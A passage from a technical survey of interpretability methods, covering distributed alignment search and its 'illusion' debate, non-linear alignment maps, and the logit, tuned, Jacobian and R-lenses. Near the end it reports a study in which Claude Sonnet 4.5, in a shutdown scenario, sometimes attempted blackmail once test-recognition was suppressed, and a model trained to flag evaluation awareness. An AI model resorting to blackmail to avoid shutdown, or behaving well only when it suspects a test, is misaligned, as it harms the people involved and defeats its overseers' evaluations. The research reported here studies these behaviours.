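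In practice, researchers test only some interventions and check only the final answer. An IIA of 1.00 means that the network's answer matched the algorithm's after every tested swap. It doesn't guarantee that the network uses the algorithm's steps on ordinary inputs, and the next result shows how IIA can be high when the network doesn't use them.

### A swap that opens a dormant path

Suppose v and w are perpendicular unit vectors. A layer's activation is +v for one value of a concept and −v for the other, but the next weight matrix maps v to zero. The matrix maps w to a nonzero vector, but no input produces activation along w, so the layer passes on no information about the concept.

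Now swap along u = (v + w)/√2, from an input at +v to one at −v. The difference between the activations is 2v, and its dot product with u is √2, so

h* = −v + √2 u = −v + (v + w) = w.

The next layer now receives a value of 1 along w, which was 0 for both original inputs, so the output can change through a path that neither input used. Projecting onto u picks up the difference between the inputs along v, and writing that difference back along u changes the component along w. Swapping along v alone or w alone would not change the output.

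Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and argue that gradient descent will tend to find it. If u = cos θ · v + sin θ · w, the swap writes a component of 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ along w. This component is largest at θ = 45°, so a method optimised to change the output will favour an equal mixture of v and w.

MLP blocks allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. Any direction in that layer is the sum of a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't.

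Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant role for it.

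Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal at the last token, both in that MLP block's hidden layer and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name (the difference between the two names' logits). A reduction of 0% means the swap has no effect on average, and a reduction above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

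| What the swap replaces | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: its read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: its unread part only | 0% | 0% |
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| Stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: its read part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: its unread part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

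In the MLP, leaving out the part of the learned direction that no weight reads removed 71% of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole hidden layer, which includes the learned direction, made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The algebra predicts both results. The lengths of the read and unread parts, 0.75 and 0.65, are also close to the equal mixture it predicts.

The stream direction behaves differently. Together, the later layers read every direction of the stream, so Makelov and colleagues counted as "read" only the 192 of 768 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads read. Leaving out the part of the learned direction outside those dimensions made little difference. The learned direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of those heads' attention to one name over the other. At a given token position, everything has to pass through the stream, so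 an earlier component's signal can't bypass the swap, as it can when the swap is in an MLP block.

The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. Subspaces of 100 dimensions showed the same illusion. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned to carry the position of a name. They still found a direction in the block's hidden layer, and its effect was even stronger than before.

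The second test was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS found single directions in MLP layers where swapping the activation along the direction changed the model's answer from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when the swap used only the read part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation barely changed the model's preference for either city.

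ROME, a method for changing a fact a model has learned, adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP block's output weights. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit has roughly the same effect as intervening on a single direction, and that this direction contains an unread part that can be chosen to pick out the right subject. An edit can therefore succeed in a block that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest this explains why Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

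### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including all five DAS authors, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is geometrical. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid directions that don't affect the next layer. Good explanations will therefore usually involve directions with a component that doesn't affect the next layer. On this view, a swap that works through such a direction reveals a fact about how the network represents things.

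They support the argument with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It takes a number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one. When the input is x = 1, replacing the component along either direction with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the part that affects the output raises it to just 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. The proposed test therefore rejects a direction that both sides agree is faithful.

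That figure depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length of about 0.45. A swap normally uses a unit vector, and Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales both parts. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, since the output along (0, 2, 1)/√5 is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy worse. It doesn't fix the test, though, because the illusory direction has the same read part once rescaled and also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The test can't separate the two directions either way, because there is only one direction to read when the output is a single number.

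Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in this network. Rotating the hidden layer can make (1, 1, 0)/√2 the axis that carries the signal, while the other two new axes are again an unread one and one that never varies. This reparameterisation preserves the network's function, so the function gives no reason to prefer either description. They argue that the corresponding change in a transformer would have to mix two separate components, an MLP block's neurons and the residual stream that bypasses them.

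Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments:

- The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Their own run of DAS got about the same score there and 70% in the residual stream.
- A fall in preference can be large without changing behaviour. If the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure reports a fall of about 50%.
- In the factual recall test, DAS fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. The only algorithm such a direction can support is "return the source's answer", and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.
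- Plots of how strongly inputs differ along the read and unread parts are correlational, and can't show which part the model uses.

The third objection is convincing, and it makes the factual recall result much weaker evidence about DAS as its developers recommend using it. The first two are less convincing. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single component that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The toy network doesn't undermine the name experiment, because the MLP block in that experiment has up to 768 read directions instead of one, and the test gave different results for the MLP and the stream. The whole-layer swap doesn't involve splitting a direction.

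The two sides agree on the algebra and most of the measurements, and they agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers. They also agree that DAS can find the position signal in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues trace the signal's entry to layer 8, where the IIA is 11% for the block's input, 48% for the attention output and 69% for the block's output.

The two groups still disagree about how to describe a layer in which two effects cancel. The MLP block can be described as containing two subspaces that both carry the name's position but have opposite effects on the output, and the swap changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues consider this real structure, just as a network that computes x − x + x really does contain more than one copy of x. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components should contain such a pair.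 They think the pair is a by-product of linear algebra in a wide layer, and the result with random weights favours their view.

The judgment depends largely on the claim. Swapping along u does change the original network's answer, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the network. But the claim that the network uses u to pass on the name's position is about ordinary inputs, and for the MLP direction, the result of the whole-layer swap contradicts it.

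### Any network can match any algorithm if the map is flexible enough

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Some concepts may be stored non-linearly, so a more flexible map might seem like an improvement. In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values that the network can actually produce from inputs, and it has five assumptions:

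- **Countable inputs.** This holds for text and for digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random weights.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
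- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. There are only countably many activations but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation new coordinates, any one of which identifies it uniquely. Each coordinate therefore determines the whole input, including whether the left pair is equal, so one of them can stand for "the left pair is equal".

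After a swap, the coordinates contain serial numbers from different inputs. No ordinary input produces that combination, so the inverse map can send it anywhere. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (A, B, C, C). Taking the value of "the left pair is equal" from the source makes it false, while the right pair stays equal, so the algorithm outputs false. The construction then defines the inverse map to send this combination to some activation from which the network outputs false. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Because networks are continuous, there are uncountably many, enough to give every combination its own activation and keep the map invertible.

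The network never has to compute whether either pair is equal, because the map looks up the answer. A rotation can't do this, since it applies the same matrix to every combination.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map and scored them on new inputs. The identity map picks out individual neurons, the linear map is an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network. On the matching task with a trained network, the identity map generally did worst. The linear map reproduced the pattern Geiger and colleagues found, with IIA much lower by layer 3. The non-linear map was close to perfect at every layer, so its scores no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities.

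On untrained networks, the most flexible map scored over 80% on the matching task. On indirect object identification with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, non-linear maps reached 100% before the models had any training. These networks can't do the task at all, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the result is a stronger objection to unrestricted maps than the theorem alone. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

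The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. If a, b and c each state that a pair of objects is equal, then "(a and b) or (b and c)" always has the same answer as "b and (a or c)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first version in its second layer. With identity and linear maps, the first version matched that layer perfectly, while the second scored about 0.75. In a network trained on the second version, the first scored about 0.65. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished in the first network, and both versions matched perfectly in the second. The scores therefore showed which algorithm a network used only when the maps were restricted.

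Flexible maps sometimes failed. The "identity of the first object" algorithm stayed near 50% with all three maps. The non-linear map could memorise 1,000 training examples, reaching over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55% even on the training data. It was apparently too small to hold the lookup table used in the proof.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because a linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map finds any algorithm one proposes. They compare it with an older debate about probes, where a powerful enough classifier can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. Proposals in that debate included measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest total description. None of these settled the question, and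 Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

### Tests for a learned subspace

Researchers should first fix the kind of map and the size of the subspace, before looking at the scores. A single direction among 3,072 neurons has 3,071 free parameters, whereas the two 256-dimensional subspaces in Geiger and colleagues' BERT experiment have about 197,000. If a rotation fails and a non-linear map succeeds, a paper should report both scores, along with the non-linear map's score on at least one algorithm that the researchers believe is wrong. The gap between the scores for the right and wrong algorithms is better evidence than either score alone. An IIA above the model's own accuracy on the task, which Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw even with linear maps, suggests that the map has learned part of the task.

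An untrained copy of the network, with the same width, should go through the same procedure. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for the matching task. It gained nothing in small networks, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the experiment as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but the rise means that even a rotation needs this control when the layer is wide. For a claim about one block, it also helps to randomise only that block, as Makelov and colleagues did, because the rest of the model can then still do the task.

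A test on held-out data can miss memorisation if the data shares names with the training set. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with new sentences, but those sentences reused names from the maps' training data. When all the test names were new, the maps failed on an untrained Pythia-410M but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The rotation also scored fairly well on the trained model. Testing with new names is therefore a good way to check for memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a dormant path, because Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction passed a test with new names and new templates.

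To check for a dormant path, one can split the direction into its read and unread parts, rescale each to length 1, and swap along each separately. The key result is how much of the effect remains when the swap uses only the read part. The length of the unread part alone is weak evidence, because a random direction in GPT-2 small's MLP layer would have an unread part of length about 0.87, more than the 0.65 of the illusory direction. In the residual stream, where the split depends on which later heads one counts, a random direction gives a baseline. On average, half its length would lie in the part that the three name-copying heads read, compared with 91% for the direction DAS found.

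The split is uninformative if the next step depends on only one direction, as in the toy network, so researchers should also swap the component's whole activation. If that has no effect but swapping one direction within the activation has a large effect, something else in the component normally cancels that direction. Researchers can then compare the component's output after the one-direction swap with its output on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2 small, the MLP block's output along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to normally differed only slightly between the two name orders. After the swap, the difference was large and reversed.

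## Judging readouts that translate one layer into another layer's coordinates

Distributed alignment search changes the axes within one layer. Other methods, called lenses, translate an activation from a middle layer into the last layer's coordinates, where the unembedding can turn it into scores for words. As in the earlier "Paris" example, a lens may show what the middle layer holds, or it may add a step that the network performs later.

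### Three maps to the vocabulary

All three of the common lenses compute

softmax(U norm(M h_ℓ + b)),

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, U is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. They differ in the matrix M and the constant b.

| Lens | M and b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | M is the identity, b = 0 | What would the model predict if it skipped the remaining layers? |
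| Tuned lens | Both fitted so that the readout matches the model's final prediction | What will the model predict, judging by this activation? |
| Jacobian lens | M = J_ℓ, the average derivative of the final layer with respect to h_ℓ; b = 0 | Which words does this activation tend to make more likely, now or later, across many contexts? |

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It works well near the output but often badly in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the covariance of activations differs more between layers that are further apart, and that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for such differences between layers.

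The Jacobian lens is from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final layer per unit change in one coordinate of h_ℓ. The lens uses the average

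J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

taken over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Even ten passages were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

### Why a fitted map can skip ahead

Suppose the position being read holds a number h and an earlier position holds a number c. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Later, attention copies c into the final state, so y = c, and no later layer uses h. The best linear prediction of y from h is 0.8h, but the derivative of y with respect to h is 0, so a fitted map would predict y from an activation that has no effect on y.

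Gurnee and colleagues saw the tuned lens do something similar on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. They number layers as percentages of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" in later layers.

In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant b. Without b, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. Since b is the same for every activation, the better predictions in those layers reflected which tokens are common rather than what the activations contained.

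Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, covering tasks such as two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked this hidden word higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens did worst overall. It recovered almost none of the hidden words on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a map trained to predict the next token.

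### What averaging the derivative keeps and loses

A derivative passes through all the later layers, so it can also show what those layers compute from a concept instead of the concept itself. Averaging over contexts reduces this problem. Suppose strengthening "spider" by one unit raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context, and raises the logit of "eight" by 5 only in the 2% of contexts that ask about legs. The derivative for a prompt that asks about legs would rank "eight" first, but the averages are 1 for "spider" and 0.1 for "eight", so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

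The average therefore describes what an activation does in typical contexts, which may differ from what it does in the present one. It can also miss an effect entirely. A direction that raises a logit by 1 in half of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the logit in every context.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a unit direction v,

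‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the response to a small push along v. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how steady the response is across later positions (ρ_τ) and how consistent it is across contexts (ρ_c). In the example of opposite effects, ρ_c is 0. In four open models, directions chosen by the Jacobian lens scored higher than random directions on all three factors. The formula doesn't involve the variance of the activations, so a direction can rank high while explaining almost none of that variance. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse combinations of lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors did.

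One way to handle context dependence is to use several averages. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. This makes the map more specific, but fitting the weights reintroduces some of the flexibility of a fitted lens.

There is a dispute about how different the average derivative is from regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point to a classical result, Stein's lemma. If h is Gaussian with covariance Σ and the output is a smooth function f(h), then

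E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is the least-squares regression slope. They conclude that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear readout, and that the approximation fails in early layers because the later computation is less linear and the activations are less Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

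The lemma also holds only if the output depends on h alone, but in a transformer the output depends on other positions too. In the example with h and c, the regression slope is still 0.8 and the derivative is still 0 even if every variable is Gaussian and every step is linear. So the lemma doesn't show that the two kinds of lens should agree, even approximately.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both gaps when they use the same lemma to extend their lens to multi-token words. Their "template lens" takes the mean activation just before a given word would appear, subtracts the mean for all words, and multiplies the result by a regularised Σ⁻¹. This makes it a Fisher discriminant, like the best probes of Sadeghi and Becker. The template lens finds "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens gives only "black". But it sometimes gives the answer already in early layers, as the tuned lens does, which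 supports the view that the problem comes from fitting correlations.

Averaging over every position may not be the best choice either. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives in Qwen3-8B, the average number of places per prompt where an intermediate concept reached the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5.

### Swapping one concept for another

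Good readouts don't show that the model uses what the lens finds, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row of UJ_ℓ. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they put the two lens vectors into the columns of a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse. The two entries of c are the amounts of each vector that best rebuild h. The swap is

h* = h + V(σ(c) − c),

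where σ exchanges the two entries. If c = (4, 1), the swap subtracts three units of the "spider" vector and adds three of the "ant" vector.

Applying this swap at every position while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the new answer became the model's first choice 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often.

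The same replacement should work for different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps such as France for China on prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original word was weak in the readout, so those concepts may be represented by directions that no single token's vector captures.

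Another experiment started from directions found without the lens. For each hidden concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time. When the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer 6% of the time.

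This is the strongest result in the paper, because the part with much less variance had much more effect. The lens selects directions by their influence on the output, which gives that part some built-in advantage. But the lens selects the "spider" vector for its influence on the word "spider", and the experiment measured whether the model then calculated the right number of legs.

A lens vector is a reading direction, because its dot product with h gives the token's score before normalisation. The swaps also change h along this vector, as people sometimes do with probe weights, though the paper's formulas leave this choice implicit. The success rates show that it often works. Comparing these swaps with swaps along the matching pattern, Σv, would show whether writing along the lens vector causes some of the failures.

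### Words that appear without being used

A readout can be correct but irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was evident but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. They made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model may have drawn on the passage itself when continuing it.

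The model can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires some count of characters. No numbers appeared in the readout while the model did this, and when the researchers mapped counts in the forties to counts in the sixties at every position, the line breaks did not move. When they asked the model for the width, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer. The absence of a word from a readout is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the information.

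The lens is also limited to single tokens and doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some readouts, even in the middle layers, and that they haven't measured how often this happens.

### The review that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review the paper publicly. The reviewer found the swaps in multi-step questions most persuasive and looked for simpler explanations of them.

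The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, with no intermediate step. Swapping France for China would change the answer because it swaps a shared "Frenchness" component. More simply, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may have a high cosine similarity, so that swapping one partly swaps the other.

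In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Both explanations predict that the two swaps should work about equally well at the same layers, so the reviewer concluded that neither explains the Claude results. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts inspected. The shared-component explanation may therefore still be right for some questions in some models.

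In further support, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Directions computed from differences in average activations had their effects at the same depths, so the ordering isn't an artifact of the lens.

The reviewer was less convinced by an experiment on a scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The reviewer suggests instead that removing the vectors mostly stopped the model from writing those words, and that the missing text then changed what it did next. The experiment does not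 rule this out, but one could test it by removing the vectors only while the model reads the prompt.

Overall, the reviewer thought the lens was good at suggesting hypotheses but less good at confirming them, partly because nobody had measured its false positive rate.

### The R-lens and the early layers

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens can't read them because the path to the output is too long.

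The R-lens, released in August 2026, was an attempt to settle this. *U-Space* (2026), which compares it with the Jacobian lens, credits it to Blank and colleagues. It leaves the model's forward computation alone and changes three rules in the backward pass that computes the derivatives:

- In a normalisation layer, it treats the size that divides the activation as a constant.
- In the activation function SiLU(z) = z·s(z), where s is the logistic function, it treats s(z) as a constant, so the slope is s(z).
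- Where an MLP block multiplies two numbers together, it gives each factor half the usual derivative.

With these rules, readouts became clearer in early layers. On the token "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On the misspelling "aganst", "against" ranked first at layer 4, whereas it never appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout at that token. The advantage was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model tested, and absent in the smallest models.

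The developers also tested the directions by ablation. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the hidden word's direction at the second-to-last token and sampled eight answers per question. On nearly every model, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing Jacobian-lens or logit-lens directions. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks), and only when the ablation was limited to the first half of the layers.

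Incorrect derivatives find directions with more effect on the model, possibly because an ablation is a large change, while a derivative describes a tiny one. At z = −2, for example, SiLU gives −0.238 and its true slope is −0.091, so a linear estimate predicts that raising z to 0 will lower the output by 0.18. Raising z to 0 actually raises the output by 0.238, which is 0.119 per unit, exactly the slope s(−2) that the R-lens uses. The rule for products works the same way. If the factors are 3 and 2, multiplying each by the product's ordinary derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 6 + 6 = 12, twice the actual product, while halving the derivatives gives 6.

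On this account, the R-lens estimates how much of the output comes from a component, while the Jacobian lens estimates the effect of a small change. The R-lens estimate is closer to what an ablation measures. If this is why the R-lens does better, its advantage should shrink or reverse for small changes, which would be easy to test.

Another explanation is that the discarded terms vary so much between contexts that they add mostly noise to the average. If so, fitting the Jacobian lens on many more passages should close some of the gap. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a different alteration, treating attention patterns as fixed, can increase the causal effect of their lens vectors.

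A third possibility is that the R-lens directions may simply carry more of the activation's variance, so that removing them does more damage of any kind. The developers compared their directions with those of other lenses, but a comparison with random directions of equal variance is still needed to test this.

These points don't invalidate the R-lens. The researchers ran the ablations on the unmodified network, so the effects are facts about that network, regardless of how the directions were chosen. But the R-lens is not the model's true derivative, so each claim based on it needs support from interventions like these.

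The early readouts are also ambiguous. Earlier research on factual recall suggests that a model first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of one person, then looks up facts about him in its MLP blocks. If "basketball" appears in the readout at layer 4, the model may have completed both steps unusually early, or the map, which runs through all the later MLP blocks, may include part of the lookup.

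The ablations can't separate these explanations. The R-lens direction for "basketball" at layer 4 is the direction that later layers turn into "basketball", and it would include whatever identifies Jordan, so removing it would hurt the answer under either explanation. The developers also trained linear probes to see how early a concept could be decoded, but the probes for athletes distinguished ten people, not their sports. A more informative test would be to train a probe for the sport on some athletes and apply it to others at layer 4. If the probe failed on the new athletes, the readout would reflect both the layer and the map.

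### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. The implementation looks sound, since replacing J with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, and the derivatives agreed with measured changes in the network to about one part in a million.

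The result doesn't contradict the original paper, which reports that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The replication didn't test whether the lens finds hidden intermediate concepts. In addition, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

A second comparison is harder to dismiss because it tested both lenses on the tokens one to five places ahead, and the Jacobian lens averages over future positions. At layer 9 of the small model, the logit lens gave those tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 higher than the Jacobian lens did, a factor of several thousand in probability. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference.

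A missing constant may explain part of the gap. If μ is the mean activation and ȳ is the mean final state, the linear approximation around the mean is

ȳ + J(h − μ),

but the lens computes only Jh. The difference, ȳ − Jμ, is the same for every activation and probably carries much of what makes common tokens likely. Actual future tokens are mostly common ones, so anyone who scores the lens on prediction should add this constant first. The omission can also affect ordinary readouts, because Jμ pushes every one of them towards the same words.

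Extreme activations are another likely cause. Excluding the first 32 positions of each passage from the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still performed much better.

In the replication, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries of J made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the lens gave only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas, and the surviving entries traced back to two coordinates known for massive activations. A lens can thus score well on next-token prediction by always giving common tokens, whatever the activation contains.

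The replication is good evidence against using the Jacobian lens as a general replacement for the logit lens. It is still unclear whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts in models as small as GPT-2, which may be able to do few of the multi-step tasks that would test this.

### The size of the lens matrix depends on the scale of each layer

Researchers sometimes compare the lens matrices themselves, for example to find the depth at which activations have most influence. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows why this can go wrong. For any positive numbers a_ℓ, some network computes the same function with the activations a_ℓh_ℓ in place of h_ℓ. Its lens matrix is

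J̃_ℓ = (a_final / a_ℓ) J_ℓ.

Doubling the activations at one layer halves its lens matrix, so the size of the matrix isn't a property of the function the network computes. The readout stays the same, because applying the rescaled matrix J̃_ℓ to the rescaled activations a_ℓh_ℓ gives J_ℓh_ℓ times a constant, which the final normalisation removes.

Unlike the function-preserving rescalings discussed earlier, this one does not give a standard transformer, because each skip connection needs an extra multiplier if a_ℓ differs between layers. A given model therefore has a definite scale at each depth, but that scale can vary for reasons unrelated to influence.

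The argument affects Yan and colleagues' finding that the total squared derivative falls with depth. In models whose residual stream activations grow longer from layer to layer, a push of length 1 is a larger share of an early activation than of a late one, so the derivative would tend to fall for that reason alone. Dividing each push by the typical activation length at its layer, and each response by the typical length at the final layer, removes the problem. Comparisons between directions within one layer don't need this correction, because it multiplies all their derivatives by the same factor.

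### Choosing a measure and a baseline

Ranks avoid the scaling problem, but conclusions drawn from them can depend on whether they are expressed as percentiles or logarithms. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, moving from rank 25 to rank 1 changes a token's percentile by only 0.0001 on a 0-to-1 scale. Mazaheri tracked a hidden variable in Qwen3.6-27B and found that its readout peaked at layer 26 by percentile and at layer 41 by log rank. A claim about the depth at which a concept appears should therefore hold under both measures.

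A stronger readout doesn't mean the model uses the variable proportionally more, either. Mazaheri found three components of the model that changed the readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A linear probe could also decode the variable on every task, including one that didn't need it, but how visible the variable was through the lens depended on the task.

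A readout also needs a baseline, because a word can reach the top 100 tokens for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measures how often a relevant name reaches the top 100 and subtracts the rate for a control name. This guards against giving credit to words that rank highly regardless of the prompt, including any that the missing constant promotes.

Finally, the lens should be fitted on the model under study. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a § sign to its answers when it recognised an evaluation. They then tried to predict the sign from 22 readouts of a Jacobian lens fitted on the model before this training, but none was reliable. The outdated lens may not be the cause, since linear probes built on the earlier model also failed, but refitting the lens would have removed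 the doubt. *Silent Dissent* fitted a new lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the published one came from the base version, and this took only 100 passages.

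## Judging features carried from one model to another

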